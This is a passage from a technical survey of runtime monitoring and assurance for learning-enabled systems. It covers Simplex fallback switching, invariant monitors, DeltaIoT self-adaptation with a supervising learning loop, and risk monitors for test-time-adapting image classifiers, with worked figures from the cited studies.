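| Artificial pancreas | 250 of 10,000, all in the first 400 | 1,000 | 0 |

After about 71,000 updates of retraining, the rover also reached its target in 970 runs, up from 865. With another 3 million updates of ordinary training instead, it succeeded in only 879 runs, and 78 runs still had an unrecoverable command. Phan and colleagues say retraining worked better because its examples were concentrated near the switching limit, while ordinary training started from random positions.

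Improvement was uneven. After 50,000 updates, runs with an unrecoverable command had fallen to 43, but runs in which the rover ran out of time had risen from 35 to 50, a setback that an operator who looked only at safety would have missed. The number of runs that ran out of time later fell to 22.

These results come from simulations in which the decision module had an accurate model of the system. The obstacles were in the same places during training and testing. Phan and colleagues also deliberately under-trained the networks for the pole and the pancreas so that there would be mistakes to correct. The rover's 8 remaining failures show that the decision module is still needed after retraining.

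The artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes, shows how weak a fallback can be. Its baseline controller turns off the insulin pump but cannot remove insulin the patient has already received. The decision module must therefore simulate how far blood sugar will fall after the pump stops. Its recoverable region only guards against blood sugar falling below 4 millimoles per litre. If the pump stayed off too long, blood sugar could rise past the upper safe limit of 11, and the switching condition would not detect this.

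### Monitors that block single actions

*A Runtime Monitoring Framework to Enforce Invariants on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Mallozzi, Castellano and colleagues at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, does not use a separate baseline controller. Designers write *invariants*, conditions that must always hold, and each has its own monitor, which is active only when the invariant applies. If an action would break an invariant, the monitor blocks it and either substitutes a safe one or has the agent choose another. The agent also loses a little reward, so it learns from being blocked.

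The test was a grid of squares on which the agent had to cross two rooms without stepping into water. The invariants included never stepping forward when facing water and turning on the light before entering a room. The researchers generated 150 grids and trained agents on each grid ten times with the monitors and ten times without. On the smallest grids, 96% of the runs with monitors learned the task, compared with 78% without. On the largest, the figures were 66% and 2%. Agents with monitors never stepped into the water, while agents that learned the task without monitors did so thousands of times on average during training.

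Some of the faster learning probably came from the designers' knowledge. Two of the monitors made the agent switch on lights and open doors, and it had to get through a door to reach the goal. The safety result depends on the agent perceiving its surroundings correctly and on the designers writing the right invariants. Mallozzi and colleagues used the monitors only during learning.

Invariants of this kind are much easier to define than a recoverable region. They are enough on a grid because the agent has no momentum and can stop just before the water. The rover does have momentum, so a rule against driving into obstacles would block its command too late.

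### NASA's runway centreline tracker

For some systems, nobody can calculate the recoverable region exactly. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) studies an uncrewed aircraft that steers itself along a runway. A neural network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading. A simple controller steers using those two estimates.

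He and Schumann ran the system in a flight simulator, with software that chose test conditions near the boundary between success and failure. They turned the results into rules that a monitor checks while the aircraft moves. For example, an aircraft near the right edge of the runway must not point further right for more than 10 seconds, and the network's estimates must neither freeze nor jump. Another rule allows the system to operate only between 9:00 and 14:30, because the network was trained on images taken at 9:00 and tracking failed in the afternoon, when the aircraft's shadow fell on the runway.

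The aircraft carries two networks. The first performs better overall but fails when dirt covers certain parts of the camera lens, while the second is less sensitive to dirt. If dirt appears on one of those parts, the monitor switches to the second network. If neither network meets the requirements, a conventional fallback takes over. A 2023 version of the paper by He and Schumann gives one full rule, which allows the monitor to switch to the second network after 11:00 if the image has been blurred for 10 seconds and that network has been inactive for at least 20 seconds. Both waiting times prevent rapid switching.

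Neither network learns during operation, and the monitor depends on this. Its map of harmful dirt positions comes from He and Schumann's tests of the first network. After retraining, dirt in a different part of the image might cause failures, so the engineers would have to repeat the analysis. Even the rule about drifting right takes the aircraft's position from the network's output. If a retrained network wrongly placed the aircraft on the centreline, the rule would be satisfied even as the aircraft rolled towards the grass. The rover's switching condition avoids both problems because it depends only on the rover, its brakes and its distance sensors.

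### When retraining needs no new safety argument

Simplex is attractive for learning systems because, in principle, the learner can change in any way without affecting the safety argument. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer for vehicles and robots that use large general-purpose models, which engineers cannot fully verify.

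In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) worked out what this promise requires. Their result covers any learner, including one replaced mid-run, under three conditions.

1. Every command from the learner passes through the monitor. The learner has no other route to the motors.
2. Engineers have certified the fallback for every state in which it may have to take over.
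3. The set of commands that the monitor would approve contains no unsafe command, except with a small known probability.

The third condition requires more than testing each command well. Suppose a monitor wrongly approves an unsafe command 5% of the time, and the learner proposes another whenever the monitor refuses. If the monitor's errors are independent, the chance that it approves at least one of ten unsafe proposals is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With 50 proposals, the chance is 92%, even if the learner isn't trying to get around the monitor.

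Phan and colleagues' rover avoids this problem because it switches to the baseline controller after the first rejected command. The Chalmers monitors can allow retries, but they apply exact rules, so repeated attempts do not get an unsafe action approved as long as perception is correct. A monitor that allowed retries and estimated safety with a neural network would be exposed to the problem.

Wan and colleagues' remedy is to have the monitor work out the whole set of approved commands from its own measurements. The probability of a safety violation over T steps is then at most

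α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T + η,

where α_t limits the probability that the approved set at step t contains an unsafe command, and η is the remaining risk in the engineers' argument about the fallback. No term depends on the learner. The terms do add up, however. A risk of 1 in 1,000 per step, at ten steps per second, makes the limit 100% after 100 seconds, which guarantees nothing. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend a fixed calculation for approving commands, so that the only statistical risk lies in estimating the system's state, and a single probability that covers this estimate for the whole run.

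They treat Simplex as a special case in which the learner makes one proposal per step and the monitor knows the state exactly, which leaves only η. On those assumptions, Phan and colleagues can retrain the rover's network as often as they like, but the assumptions about everything else still need checking. Worn brakes would make the certified stopping distance wrong. If retraining ran on the same processor as the decision module and slowed it by 0.3 seconds, the rover could hit an obstacle even with a correct switching condition. A monitor that relaxed its checks whenever the learner reported high confidence would also break the guarantee, because retraining can change that confidence.

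The guarantee covers only the safety requirement. A retrained rover that never reached its target would still meet that requirement, because the fallback controls the rover for more of the time when the learner's proposals are poor. Assuring performance on the rest of the task requires a separate measurement, such as the share of runs that reach the target.

### When the monitor's measurements are wrong

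Phan and colleagues assume that both controllers know the full state of the system, but real sensors have errors. Suppose each of the rover's 32 distance sensors has an error range that contains the true distance 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 32 ranges are correct at once is only about 19%. Wan and colleagues warn against treating such a set of ranges as a 95% guarantee about the whole state.

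They also prove a limit that applies to every monitor. Consider two states that produce similar readings, where a certain command is safe in the first and unsafe in the second. Let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two states give to any set of readings. Let α be the highest acceptable probability that the monitor approves an unsafe command in the second state, and β the probability that it refuses the safe command in the first. Then

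α + β + δ ≥ 1.

If δ is 0.10 and the designers accept an α of 0.05, any monitor using the same readings must refuse the safe command at least 85% of the time. To avoid these refusals, designers can add a sensor that distinguishes the two states, show in advance that the dangerous state cannot occur, or restrict the learner to commands that are safe in both states.

This limit deals with errors whose probabilities are known, whereas Al-Eryani considers measurements that may be wrong by any amount, with no known error rate. Suppose two gauges measure the distance to an obstacle and one of them may be wrong. If they read 0.3 m and 0.9 m, the monitor cannot tell which is right. With three gauges, it can rely on two that agree. In general, if up to q measurements may be wrong and nobody knows which, the monitor must be able to work out the safety-relevant quantity after losing any 2q of them.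 Al-Eryani proves that, without measurement noise, this condition is both necessary and sufficient for a monitor that intervenes only when the system has left its normal operating zone. Its necessity also depends on whether the system can reach the states that the faulty readings would hide.

The monitor needs to recover only the quantity that determines safety, which can be much easier than recovering the full state. Al-Eryani's main example is a simulated radio network with six cells and eight measurements, in which a learned controller balances the load. A monitor that had to know the load in every cell could tolerate one bad measurement, while one that only had to check a limit on total load could tolerate three. With three trusted counters inside the base stations, the monitor could work without any of the six measurements from users' phones. These results come from one small, simplified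 network, and Al-Eryani emphasizes the mechanism more than the figures.

The calculation is also sensitive to the model it uses. When Al-Eryani fitted a model of the network to recorded data, an error of about 0.14% raised the apparent tolerance from one bad measurement to three, making the monitor look much more robust than it was. Al-Eryani recommends reporting how clearly the measurements separate safe from unsafe states, because that margin hardly changed.

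If the condition fails, a monitor can still protect the system by assuming the worst state that fits the readings. It may then keep the system in the fallback much of the time unnecessarily, which reduces availability. In one simulation with bad measurements, such a monitor kept the load at or below 58% of the limit. The same monitor failed when it used an estimate from several steps earlier without projecting it forward to the present.

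Correct measurements do not help if the fallback is too weak. In another simulation, Al-Eryani added real extra load to one cell. The fallback handled 2 extra sessions per period but not 5. With 5, the monitor measured the load correctly and switched when it should have, but the fallback could not shed load fast enough.

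## A sensor network whose learning component is itself supervised

A Simplex monitor checks one command at a time because a rover needs its next command within a fraction of a second. DeltaIoT, a wireless sensor network on the computer science campus of KU Leuven in Belgium, changes only every few minutes, so there is time to compare all the available configurations before choosing one. Researchers use the network and a simulated version of it to compare methods of self-adaptation.

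The network has 15 battery-powered sensor nodes, called *motes*. Some read access cards at laboratory doors, and others detect people or measure temperature. The motes send their readings by radio to a central gateway, and distant motes pass their packets through nearer ones. Communication runs in cycles of 9.5 minutes.

DeltaIoT must lose no more than 10% of its packets, averaged over 12 hours, and use as little energy as possible. These goals conflict because a stronger signal reduces packet loss but drains the batteries faster. Conditions also change, because weather and nearby Wi-Fi interfere with the radio links and traffic depends on how many people are in the buildings.

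The gateway can change each mote's transmission power. If a mote has two onward links, the gateway can also change how the mote divides its packets between them, in steps of 20%. Software uses recent interference to calculate the power each link needs, so only the divisions are left to choose. Each division has six possible values, and three motes have two links, so there are 6³ = 216 configurations.

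### Simulating every configuration before choosing one

ActivFORMS, Weyns and Iftikhar's method, uses *statistical model checking* to compare the configurations while the system is running. The software runs a model many times with random events and counts how often a requirement fails.

1. The software puts the latest interference and traffic readings into a model of the network, together with one candidate configuration.
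2. It picks a mote and follows a packet towards the gateway. At each hop, the packet may disappear, with a probability that depends on the quality of the link.
3. It repeats this many times. The share of packets that disappear is the estimated packet loss.
4. It estimates energy use from 30 runs of a second model, then moves on to the next configuration.
5. It discards every configuration with an estimated loss of 10% or more and chooses the one that uses least energy from the rest.

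In one cycle, the current configuration had an estimated loss of 11.3% and an energy use of 12.88 coulombs. The software replaced it with one estimated at 9.5% and 12.75 coulombs. If no configuration qualifies, the network falls back to having every mote transmit at full power and send a copy of each packet over all its links.

The number of runs determines how far the estimate may be from the model's true probability. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives a number that is always sufficient:

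N ≥ ln(2/α) / (2ε²).

Here ε is the largest acceptable error and α is the acceptable chance of a larger one. Halving the error takes four times as many runs, while reducing α adds far fewer. The tool that Weyns and Iftikhar used needs fewer runs than the formula gives because it stops as soon as the estimate is precise enough. Their measured times for one configuration still follow the same pattern.

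| Largest error | Chance of a larger error | Runs by the formula | Measured time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 5% | 738 | 8 ms |
| 5 percentage points | 1% | 1,060 | 15 ms |
| 1 percentage point | 5% | 18,445 | 204 ms |

On the real network, the allowed error was 1 percentage point, with a 10% chance of a larger one. A configuration estimated to lose 9.5% of packets could therefore lose 10.5%. With 216 estimates per cycle, about 22 could be wrong by more than a point. Choosing the configuration that uses the least energy among those that appear to qualify also favours configurations whose packet loss is underestimated.

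Even so, the method worked well in 12-hour tests on the real network. Weyns and Iftikhar compared it with the fallback setting and with an exhaustive method, which calculates each probability exactly.

| Method | Configurations checked per cycle | Average packet loss | Average energy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full power, duplicate packets | None | 2.6% | 17.2 C |
| Statistical model checking | 216 | 4.9% | 12.5 C |
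| Exhaustive checking | About 8 | 6.1% | 13.3 C |

Statistical checking took 37 seconds on average. The exhaustive method used all of its 8 minutes and still left most of the configurations unchecked, so rough estimates of every option led to a better choice than exact figures for a few. But the test lasted only twelve hours, which is short for a network that should run for years on its batteries.

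### A learned predictor and its weakness

The number of configurations grows quickly with the size of the network, reaching 7,776 with 25 motes. Checking 216 configurations took 37 seconds, so checking all 7,776 would take about 22 minutes, more than two full cycles, even if each simulation took no longer than before.

Engineers therefore add a model that learns from earlier cycles to predict a configuration's packet loss and energy use from its settings and the current conditions. The software can then simulate only the promising configurations or skip simulation altogether. The model is fast but reliable only in conditions similar to those it has learned from.

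In *Lifelong Self-Adaptation*, Gheibi and Weyns (2022) tested such a predictor in the DeltaIoT simulator, with extra radio noise of the kind that machinery on a building site might cause. In normal conditions, the configurations it chose had a median packet loss of 6.23%, close to the 5.25% of the best possible configurations. During the interference, its configurations lost 19.56% of packets, compared with 8.84% for the best possible ones.

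The predictor adjusted itself after every new example, but by smaller and smaller amounts, which probably made it slow to respond to changes that came late.

### A second loop that watches the learner

Gheibi and Weyns's remedy, *lifelong self-adaptation*, adds a second feedback loop above the one that runs the network. The second loop's four components look for new *tasks*, meaning conditions different enough that the predictor needs retraining, and update the predictor to handle them.

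1. The knowledge manager stores a record of every cycle. For DeltaIoT, this contains the conditions and measured performance, the state of the predictor, and the changes made to the network.
2. The task manager examines the latest 20 records and decides whether they belong to a known task. For each known task it keeps an *autoencoder*, a neural network that learns to encode typical data. It compares the autoencoder's outputs for the new records with its outputs for the task's stored records. If a statistical test finds a significant difference for every known task, the task manager declares a new one.
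3. The knowledge-based learner decides how to update the predictor. It requests data for the task, searches for good training settings, retrains the predictor and installs the new version.
4. The task-based knowledge miner supplies that data, up to 1,000 recent records in this case. It can also ask a person for correct answers.

The task manager acts as the monitor. It detects unfamiliar data rather than bad predictions, so it may trigger retraining when the predictor is still accurate. Such a false alarm wastes only some computing time. Over 1,500 cycles it counted 18 tasks, although there were only two long periods of interference. A bigger weakness is that the published algorithm installs the retrained predictor without first testing it against the old one.

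### Results with radio interference and ageing gas sensors

The 1,500 simulated cycles represented ten days of operation. Gheibi and Weyns compared the learner alone with two versions of lifelong self-adaptation, one of which could switch to a second kind of learner designed for changing data. The baseline always had access to the true best configuration.

| Method | Median packet loss during interference |
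|---|---|
| Best possible choice | 8.84% |
| Learner alone | 19.56% |
| Learner with the second loop | 11.53% |
| Second loop with a choice of two learners | 10.02% |

A fifth method, which retrained the predictor on all past data in every cycle, performed about as well as the second loop. But its training time kept growing, and after 6,500 cycles (about six weeks) an update would have taken longer than the time available. The evidence therefore suggests that lifelong self-adaptation can keep a predictor current with less training time than full retraining, but not that it makes the predictor more accurate.

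This study measured success with a utility score that weighted packet loss at 80% and energy use at 20%, instead of Weyns and Iftikhar's 10% limit on packet loss. By that score, the second loop came within 1% or 2% of the best possible choices, while the learner alone fell 12% short. Yet the median packet loss of 11.53% was above the 10% limit, and the first period of interference lasted about 40 hours. A monitor that checked that limit would probably have raised an alarm while the utility score still looked good.

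Their other test used three years of recordings from 16 chemical sensors. A classifier had to identify which gas a simulated plant was producing, but the readings drifted as the sensors aged. Over about 13,700 cycles, a classifier trained only once was right 35% of the time. One that retrained on the most recent batch of data reached 77%, and adding the second loop raised this to 88%. For each new task, the second loop also had an operator identify the gas in the five readings, out of 20, that the classifier was least certain about. The experiment does not separate the benefit of these extra labels from that of detecting new tasks.

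### When new kinds of configuration appear

Changing conditions can also alter what the configurations can achieve. *Dealing with Drift of Adaptation Spaces in Learning-based Self-Adaptive Systems* (Gheibi and Weyns, 2022) studied this problem on a simulated network with 16 motes and 1,296 configurations.

Before release, people divided the possible results into classes, each a region on a chart of packet loss against energy use, and ranked the classes by preference. During operation, the software simulated configurations in random order until it found one in the best class. If none was in that class, it looked for one in the next best class. It could often stop long before simulating all 1,296 configurations.

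After cycle 250, new interference moved many configurations into parts of the chart that no class covered. The software treated these as outliers, so it could pass over a good configuration and choose a worse one from an existing class. Average packet loss rose to 38.03%, compared with 17.65% for an ideal classifier that had all the classes from the start.

The second loop looked for new classes every ten cycles by counting the results that lay more than three standard deviations from the centre of every known class. If these made up at least 20% of the total, it fitted new classes to them and showed an operator the chart. The operator could redraw the classes and place them in the ranking. The table gives the averages after the new classes appeared, including those for an existing method that uses predictions to decide which configurations to simulate.

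| Method | Packet loss | Utility (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal classifier | 17.65% | 0.81 |
| Existing method with fixed classes | 37.32% | 0.59 |
| Second loop without an operator | 38.04% | 0.58 |
| Second loop with an operator | 17.96% | 0.80 |

Without an operator, the second loop made no difference. It could find new classes, but nobody had ranked them, so the software had no basis for choosing them. This fits Onnes's view that people must decide what counts as good. The ranking is a prescription, and somebody has to extend it when the system becomes able to do something new.

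The researchers repeated the test with two orders of preference and six orders in which the classes appeared. Average utility was 0.79 with an operator and 0.68 without. The operator made a clear difference in three of the six orders of appearance, and every method did well in the other three.

The "operator" in these tests was a program that ranked new classes by a fixed preference. A real operator would be slower and might make mistakes. If the new classes appeared in the evening and nobody ranked them until morning, the network could lose more than a third of its packets all night.

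### Renewing the evidence

Retraining a predictor or adding a class always makes some earlier evidence out of date, so the network needs constantly renewed evidence, which Weyns, Bencomo and colleagues call *perpetual assurances*.

In DeltaIoT, some evidence stays valid longer than other evidence. The simulated estimates hold for about one cycle, after which the software makes new ones. The proof that the feedback loop follows its own logic holds until somebody changes the loop. The field measurements that relate transmission power to signal quality date from before deployment, and new walls or equipment could make them wrong.

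People renew evidence when the requirements change. Weyns and Iftikhar added a limit on delay to the running network. They wrote a model of delay, verified the revised feedback loop, and loaded it while the old loop was idle. In one cycle, the software chose a configuration with an estimated delay of 4.8% of the cycle time because of the new limit. Without the limit, it would have chosen one with a delay of 14.9%.

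Engineers often organise such evidence in an *assurance case*, a structured argument that divides a broad claim, such as "this robot is acceptably safe", into smaller claims with evidence for each. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to automate part of this work. Engineers write requirements in a restricted form of English. Software then translates them into formal statements, checks them against a model of the robot's software and adds the results to the assurance case. It can repeat these steps automatically when the robot's software changes, but a person must still rewrite any requirement that changes.

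### Checking an adaptation before carrying it out

Yan and colleagues' method could support a check that the European research project RoboSAPIENS adds to the MAPE-K loop. This check, called *Legitimate*, comes between planning a change and executing it, and turns MAPE-K into MAPLE-K. If a robot that takes laptops apart cannot loosen a screw, the planning step might propose a different tool or more force. The Legitimate step then tests the plan, for example on a *digital twin*, a virtual copy of the robot that engineers keep up to date. The robot carries out the plan only if it passes.

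CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, the project's official report for January 2024 to June 2025, also describes a "trustworthiness checker" beside the robot's controller that checks during operation whether the assumptions behind the approval still hold. For example, a plan to move a robot arm quickly might be safe only while nobody is nearby, so approving it in advance would not be enough.

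*Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) describes a different system with a strict check of this kind. A language model generates plans as lists of rules. The software calculates two bounds on the worst-case probability of meeting each requirement, and accepts a plan only if the less favourable bound reaches the required level. In one example, it rejected a plan with a worst-case probability of 0.793 because the requirement was 0.8. If no stored plan passes, the software generates a new one, but does not deploy it if it also fails.

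The same rule would make DeltaIoT reject the configuration with an estimated loss of 9.5% and a possible error of one percentage point. The rule would reduce bad choices, but the network would have fewer configurations to choose from and would use its fallback more often.

RoboSAPIENS has so far produced mainly designs, software tools and tests of individual parts. *Search-based Generation of Waypoints for Triggering Self-Adaptations in Maritime Autonomous Vessels* (2025) describes the project as still in an early phase of building the MAPLE-K loop into its robots. Two later pieces of work address parts of the loop:

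- *Out of Distribution Detection in Self-adaptive Robots with AI-powered Digital Twins* (2025) uses a digital twin to detect unfamiliar conditions, with two industrial case studies.
- *UAMTERS* (2026) evaluates the tests on which the Legitimate step depends. It uses mutation analysis, in which engineers introduce deliberate faults and see whether the tests catch them.

*Reliable, Adaptable Robotics for Industry*, an announcement from the Fraunhofer Institute for Factory Operation and Automation (IFF) in Germany, reports on a robot that works beside people. The robot moves fast when its work area is empty and slows down when someone approaches, with a speed limit that depends on which part of the body it might hit. Researchers test changes on a digital twin first. Neither this announcement nor the CORDIS report gives figures for how often the Legitimate step approves an unsafe change or rejects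 a safe one. The RoboSAPIENS work plan schedules tests of the whole platform on four laboratory cases for months 21 to 36, ending in December 2026.

### When the runtime model is wrong

All these checks depend on a model of the system and its surroundings, and the model may be wrong. Suppose DeltaIoT's formula for converting signal quality into packet loss gives 5% for each of two hops, when the true figure is 8%. The estimated loss over both hops is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%, which meets the requirement, but the real loss is 1 − 0.92² = 15.4%. More simulations would only bring the estimate closer to 9.75%. The error range from statistical model checking accounts for randomness in the simulations but not for mistakes in the model.

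Learning can propagate a mistake in the simulation model. In the study of new configuration classes, the software classified configurations by their simulated results. Gheibi and Weyns also built the ideal classifier from simulated results, so comparing its classifications with the software's could not reveal a mistake in the model that both relied on. Weyns and Iftikhar's test on the real network is better evidence about such mistakes because the measured packet loss stayed well below the limit, though the measurements covered only 12 hours.

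Verifying a model once is not enough if the model changes along with the system. *Verification of Digital Twins using Classical and Statistical Model Checking* (2025) makes this argument about digital twins. It cites interviews in which 13 of 19 practitioners said they validated their digital twin by comparing its behaviour with that of the real system.

DeltaIoT could make the same comparison during operation, since the gateway measures packet loss. Its 15 motes send at most 150 packets in a cycle. If losses are independent, chance alone typically moves the measured loss by about 2.4 percentage points. The difference between 9.75% and 15.4% loss would therefore be clear within a few cycles. However, this comparison tests only the configuration in use. If the model overestimates packet loss for another configuration, the software may never try that configuration, and the error would go undetected.

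The fallback needs a similar safeguard. DeltaIoT switches to full power when its model finds no acceptable configuration, so overly optimistic predictions may prevent the switch. A separate monitor could trigger it when measured packet loss stays above 10%, whatever the model predicts. In Weyns and Iftikhar's tests, full power used about 38% more energy than the configurations chosen by simulation, so a false alarm would shorten battery life but not interrupt the network.

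## An image classifier that adapts without correct answers

DeltaIoT's gateway can count the packets that arrive, so a monitor can compare the software's estimates with what happened. A monitor for an image classifier usually has no comparable measurement. If the classifier sorts satellite photographs by land use, for example, somebody would have to look at them to find its mistakes. Some classifiers nevertheless change their own weights during use to cope with images unlike those they were trained on, which engineers call *test-time adaptation*. A monitor for such a classifier has to estimate the error rate without labels, for a model that changes with every batch of images.

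### How TENT adapts

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, introduced a method that many later ones build on. TENT changes a classifier so that its predictions become more certain. It measures uncertainty by *entropy*,

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … ),

where p₁ is the probability that the model gives to the first class, and so on. If there are three classes and the model gives them 60%, 30% and 10%, the entropy is 0.90. If it gives them 90%, 8% and 2%, the entropy is 0.38. Neither calculation uses the correct answer. Wang and colleagues found that predictions with lower entropy are more often right, so they expected that lowering the entropy would also lower the error rate.

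TENT works on the model's normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network.

1. A batch of images arrives, for example 64. Each normalisation layer subtracts the batch's average from its signals and divides by their spread, so that darker or noisier images produce signals of a familiar size.
2. The layer then multiplies each signal by one adjustable number and adds another. The model makes its predictions.
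3. TENT calculates the average entropy of those predictions and moves the adjustable numbers slightly in the direction that lowers it. The new numbers apply from the next batch.

These numbers make up less than 1% of the model's parameters, and the rest stay fixed. Wang and colleagues tested TENT on ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes with artificial damage such as noise, blur or fog at five levels of severity. TENT's error rate was 44.0%, compared with 49.9% when the layers only recalculated their averages and spreads. But TENT increased the error rate from 71.3% to 79.8% when a model trained on handwritten digits was tested on house numbers.

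### How adaptation collapses

Entropy is a proxy, and a model can lower it without becoming more accurate. If it adapted to a single image, it could give all the probability to the class it already rated most likely. Wang and colleagues guard against this by adjusting the same few numbers for a whole batch of images. But a model can still reach low entropy by putting every image in the batch in the same class.

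Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) reported this in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*. Entropy minimisation worked well on images with moderate noise, but on images with the strongest noise the model gradually came to predict the same class for every image, a failure engineers call *model collapse*.

In *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) trace it to a bias that exists before adaptation starts. The table shows three of their tests. In the first two, a model trained on breast tissue images from one hospital had to find tumours in images from two other hospitals.

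| Test images | Class | True share | Predicted share before adaptation | Predicted share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue, hospital 4 | Normal | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Tissue, hospital 5 | Normal | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| ImageNet-C, thick fog | Geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

Fog probably makes many scenes look like a geyser to the model. Adaptation makes the model more certain of these wrong answers and pulls similar images into the same class, so the next update starts from a stronger bias. At hospital 4, the bias was mild and adaptation reduced it. At hospital 5, the adapted model found no tumours, although half the images contained one.

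Kang and Guo (2026) prove part of this mechanism in *CAMA*. Once the model ranks the same class first for every image in a batch, the average probability of that class is at least e^(−H), where H is the batch's average entropy. At an entropy of 0.69 this minimum is 50%, and at 0.01 it is 99%. So once every image has the same top class, the collapse becomes more complete as the model does better on its own training objective. Kang and Guo observed collapse in nearly every model they tested that was trained on images paired with text.

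Simple warning signs exist, but none estimates the error rate, and each has other weaknesses. Niu and colleagues restore the original parameters when the average entropy becomes extremely low. This catches a complete collapse, but a model can make many confident mistakes before then. Growth in the weights is also a poor guide, because *RDumb* (2023) found that it became apparent only after the collapse. Counting how often the model predicts each class would have exposed the geyser predictions, but, as in the insurance office, a count alone cannot show whether the model or its inputs have changed.

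### Testing for harm instead of change

In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) designed a monitor for models that adapt without correct answers. It builds on *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, in which Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) argued that an alarm should depend on whether a change hurts performance. In one of Podkopaev and Ramdas's tests, a network trained on clean images of handwritten digits coped with some kinds of damage but failed when the digits were shifted sideways, a change a person would hardly notice. A data-drift detector could have raised an alarm in every case, even when the network coped.

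Podkopaev and Ramdas assumed a fixed model and labels that arrive after each prediction, perhaps with a delay. Schirmer and colleagues first extended the method to a model that changes. Let p₁, p₂, …, p_t be the successive versions of the model, and let R_k(p_k) be the risk of version k on the data it receives at step k. The *running risk* is the average so far:

R̄_t = (R₁(p₁) + R₂(p₂) + … + R_t(p_t)) / t.

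The running risk counts each version of the model only on the batch it handled. This risk must never exceed the original model's risk on the original kind of data by more than a tolerance the designers choose.

Neither risk is known exactly, so the monitor needs a margin of error for each. An ordinary margin is enough for the original risk because engineers measure that risk only once, before release. The running risk is harder to handle because the monitor checks it after every batch, and each check adds another chance of a false alarm. The checks reuse earlier data, so the total chance of a false alarm rises more slowly than it would with independent checks, but it still rises. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated a standard margin set for a 10% error rate. The error rate stayed within 10% when they checked once, but soon exceeded it when they checked continuously.

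Their solution is a *confidence sequence*, a series of bounds that hold simultaneously at all times. For a lower bound L_t, the probability that L_t ever exceeds the true running risk is at most a chosen number α_test. The margin has to be wider than an ordinary one, but the operator can check the bound as often as they like.

With U as the upper bound on the original risk, the alarm rule is

L_t > U + tolerance.

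A false alarm can happen only if L_t was above the true running risk at some step or U was below the true original risk. The first has a probability of at most α_test and the second at most α_source, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α_test + α_source. Schirmer and colleagues set α_test to 17.5% and α_source to 2.5%, which limits that chance to 20%.

The 20% chance of a false alarm covers the whole time the monitor runs. By comparison, the stricter limit of 10 letters in the insurance office gave a false alarm in one or two weeks out of 100, which amounts to a chance of about 40% to 65% of at least one false alarm over a year.

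### The alarm rule in numbers

Suppose a classifier gets 200 of 1,000 labelled images wrong before release. Its measured error rate is 20%. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 4.3 percentage points at an α_source of 2.5%, so the upper bound U is 24.3%. With a tolerance of 5 points, the monitor raises an alarm when the lower bound on the running risk exceeds 29.3%.

Once the classifier is in use, camera noise raises its error rate to around 35%, starting with the first batch. We assume for now that labels are available.

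| Batches so far | Measured running error | Margin | Lower bound | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34% | 9 points | 25% | No |
| 20 | 35% | 6 points | 29% | No |
| 30 | 36% | 5 points | 31% | Yes |

The classifier violated its requirement from the start, but the monitor needed up to 30 batches to confirm this. Most of this delay comes from limiting false alarms.

The running average can cause a longer delay, which grows with the length of good performance before a failure. Suppose the classifier's error rate is 20% for 100 batches and then jumps to 50%. The running average takes about 20 more batches to reach the permitted 25% and about 45 to reach 29.3%, even with no margin for uncertainty in the measurements. After 1,000 good batches, these figures would be about 200 and 450.

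As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm when any test does. This method no longer limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. If each test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, the method guarantees only that the average time to a false alarm is at least 1,000 steps. Schirmer and colleagues suggest accepting a weaker guarantee of this kind where late detection is worse than a false alarm.

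### Replacing labels with the model's uncertainty

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) removed the need for labels during operation, though still for a fixed model. They trained a second model to predict the size of the first model's error on each input. These predictions were poor, but the monitor only had to separate inputs with large errors from the rest. It raised an alarm when the share of inputs with a predicted error above a threshold grew too much. In tests on four tabular datasets, including house prices and bicycle rentals, it detected 83% of the harmful changes, and 11% of its alarms were false. Monitoring the average predicted error instead detected 67%, and 41% of the alarms were false.

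Schirmer and colleagues use the classifier's uncertainty as their proxy instead of the second model. They define uncertainty as 1 minus the probability of the most probable class. If that class is "airport" at 70%, the uncertainty is 0.3. The monitor flags every prediction whose uncertainty is above a threshold.

The error rate can then be split up exactly:

error rate = flagged − flagged but right + not flagged but wrong.

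Without labels, the monitor can observe only the first term. For the second it uses the share of flagged but right predictions among the 1,000 labelled images from before release. It leaves out the third. The result is a lower bound on the running error rate provided that, on average over time,

flagged but right now ≤ flagged but right before release + not flagged but wrong now.

The method depends on this assumption. The invented figures below, all percentages of the images, show what happens when it holds and when it does not.

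| | Before release | Noisy images | Overcautious model | Overconfident model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and wrong | 14 | 33 | 15 | 4 |
| Flagged but right | 8 | 12 | 30 | 1 |
| Not flagged but wrong | 6 | 10 | 2 | 50 |
| True error rate | 20 | 43 | 17 | 54 |
| Monitor's estimate (flagged − 8) | 14 | 37 | 37 | −3 |

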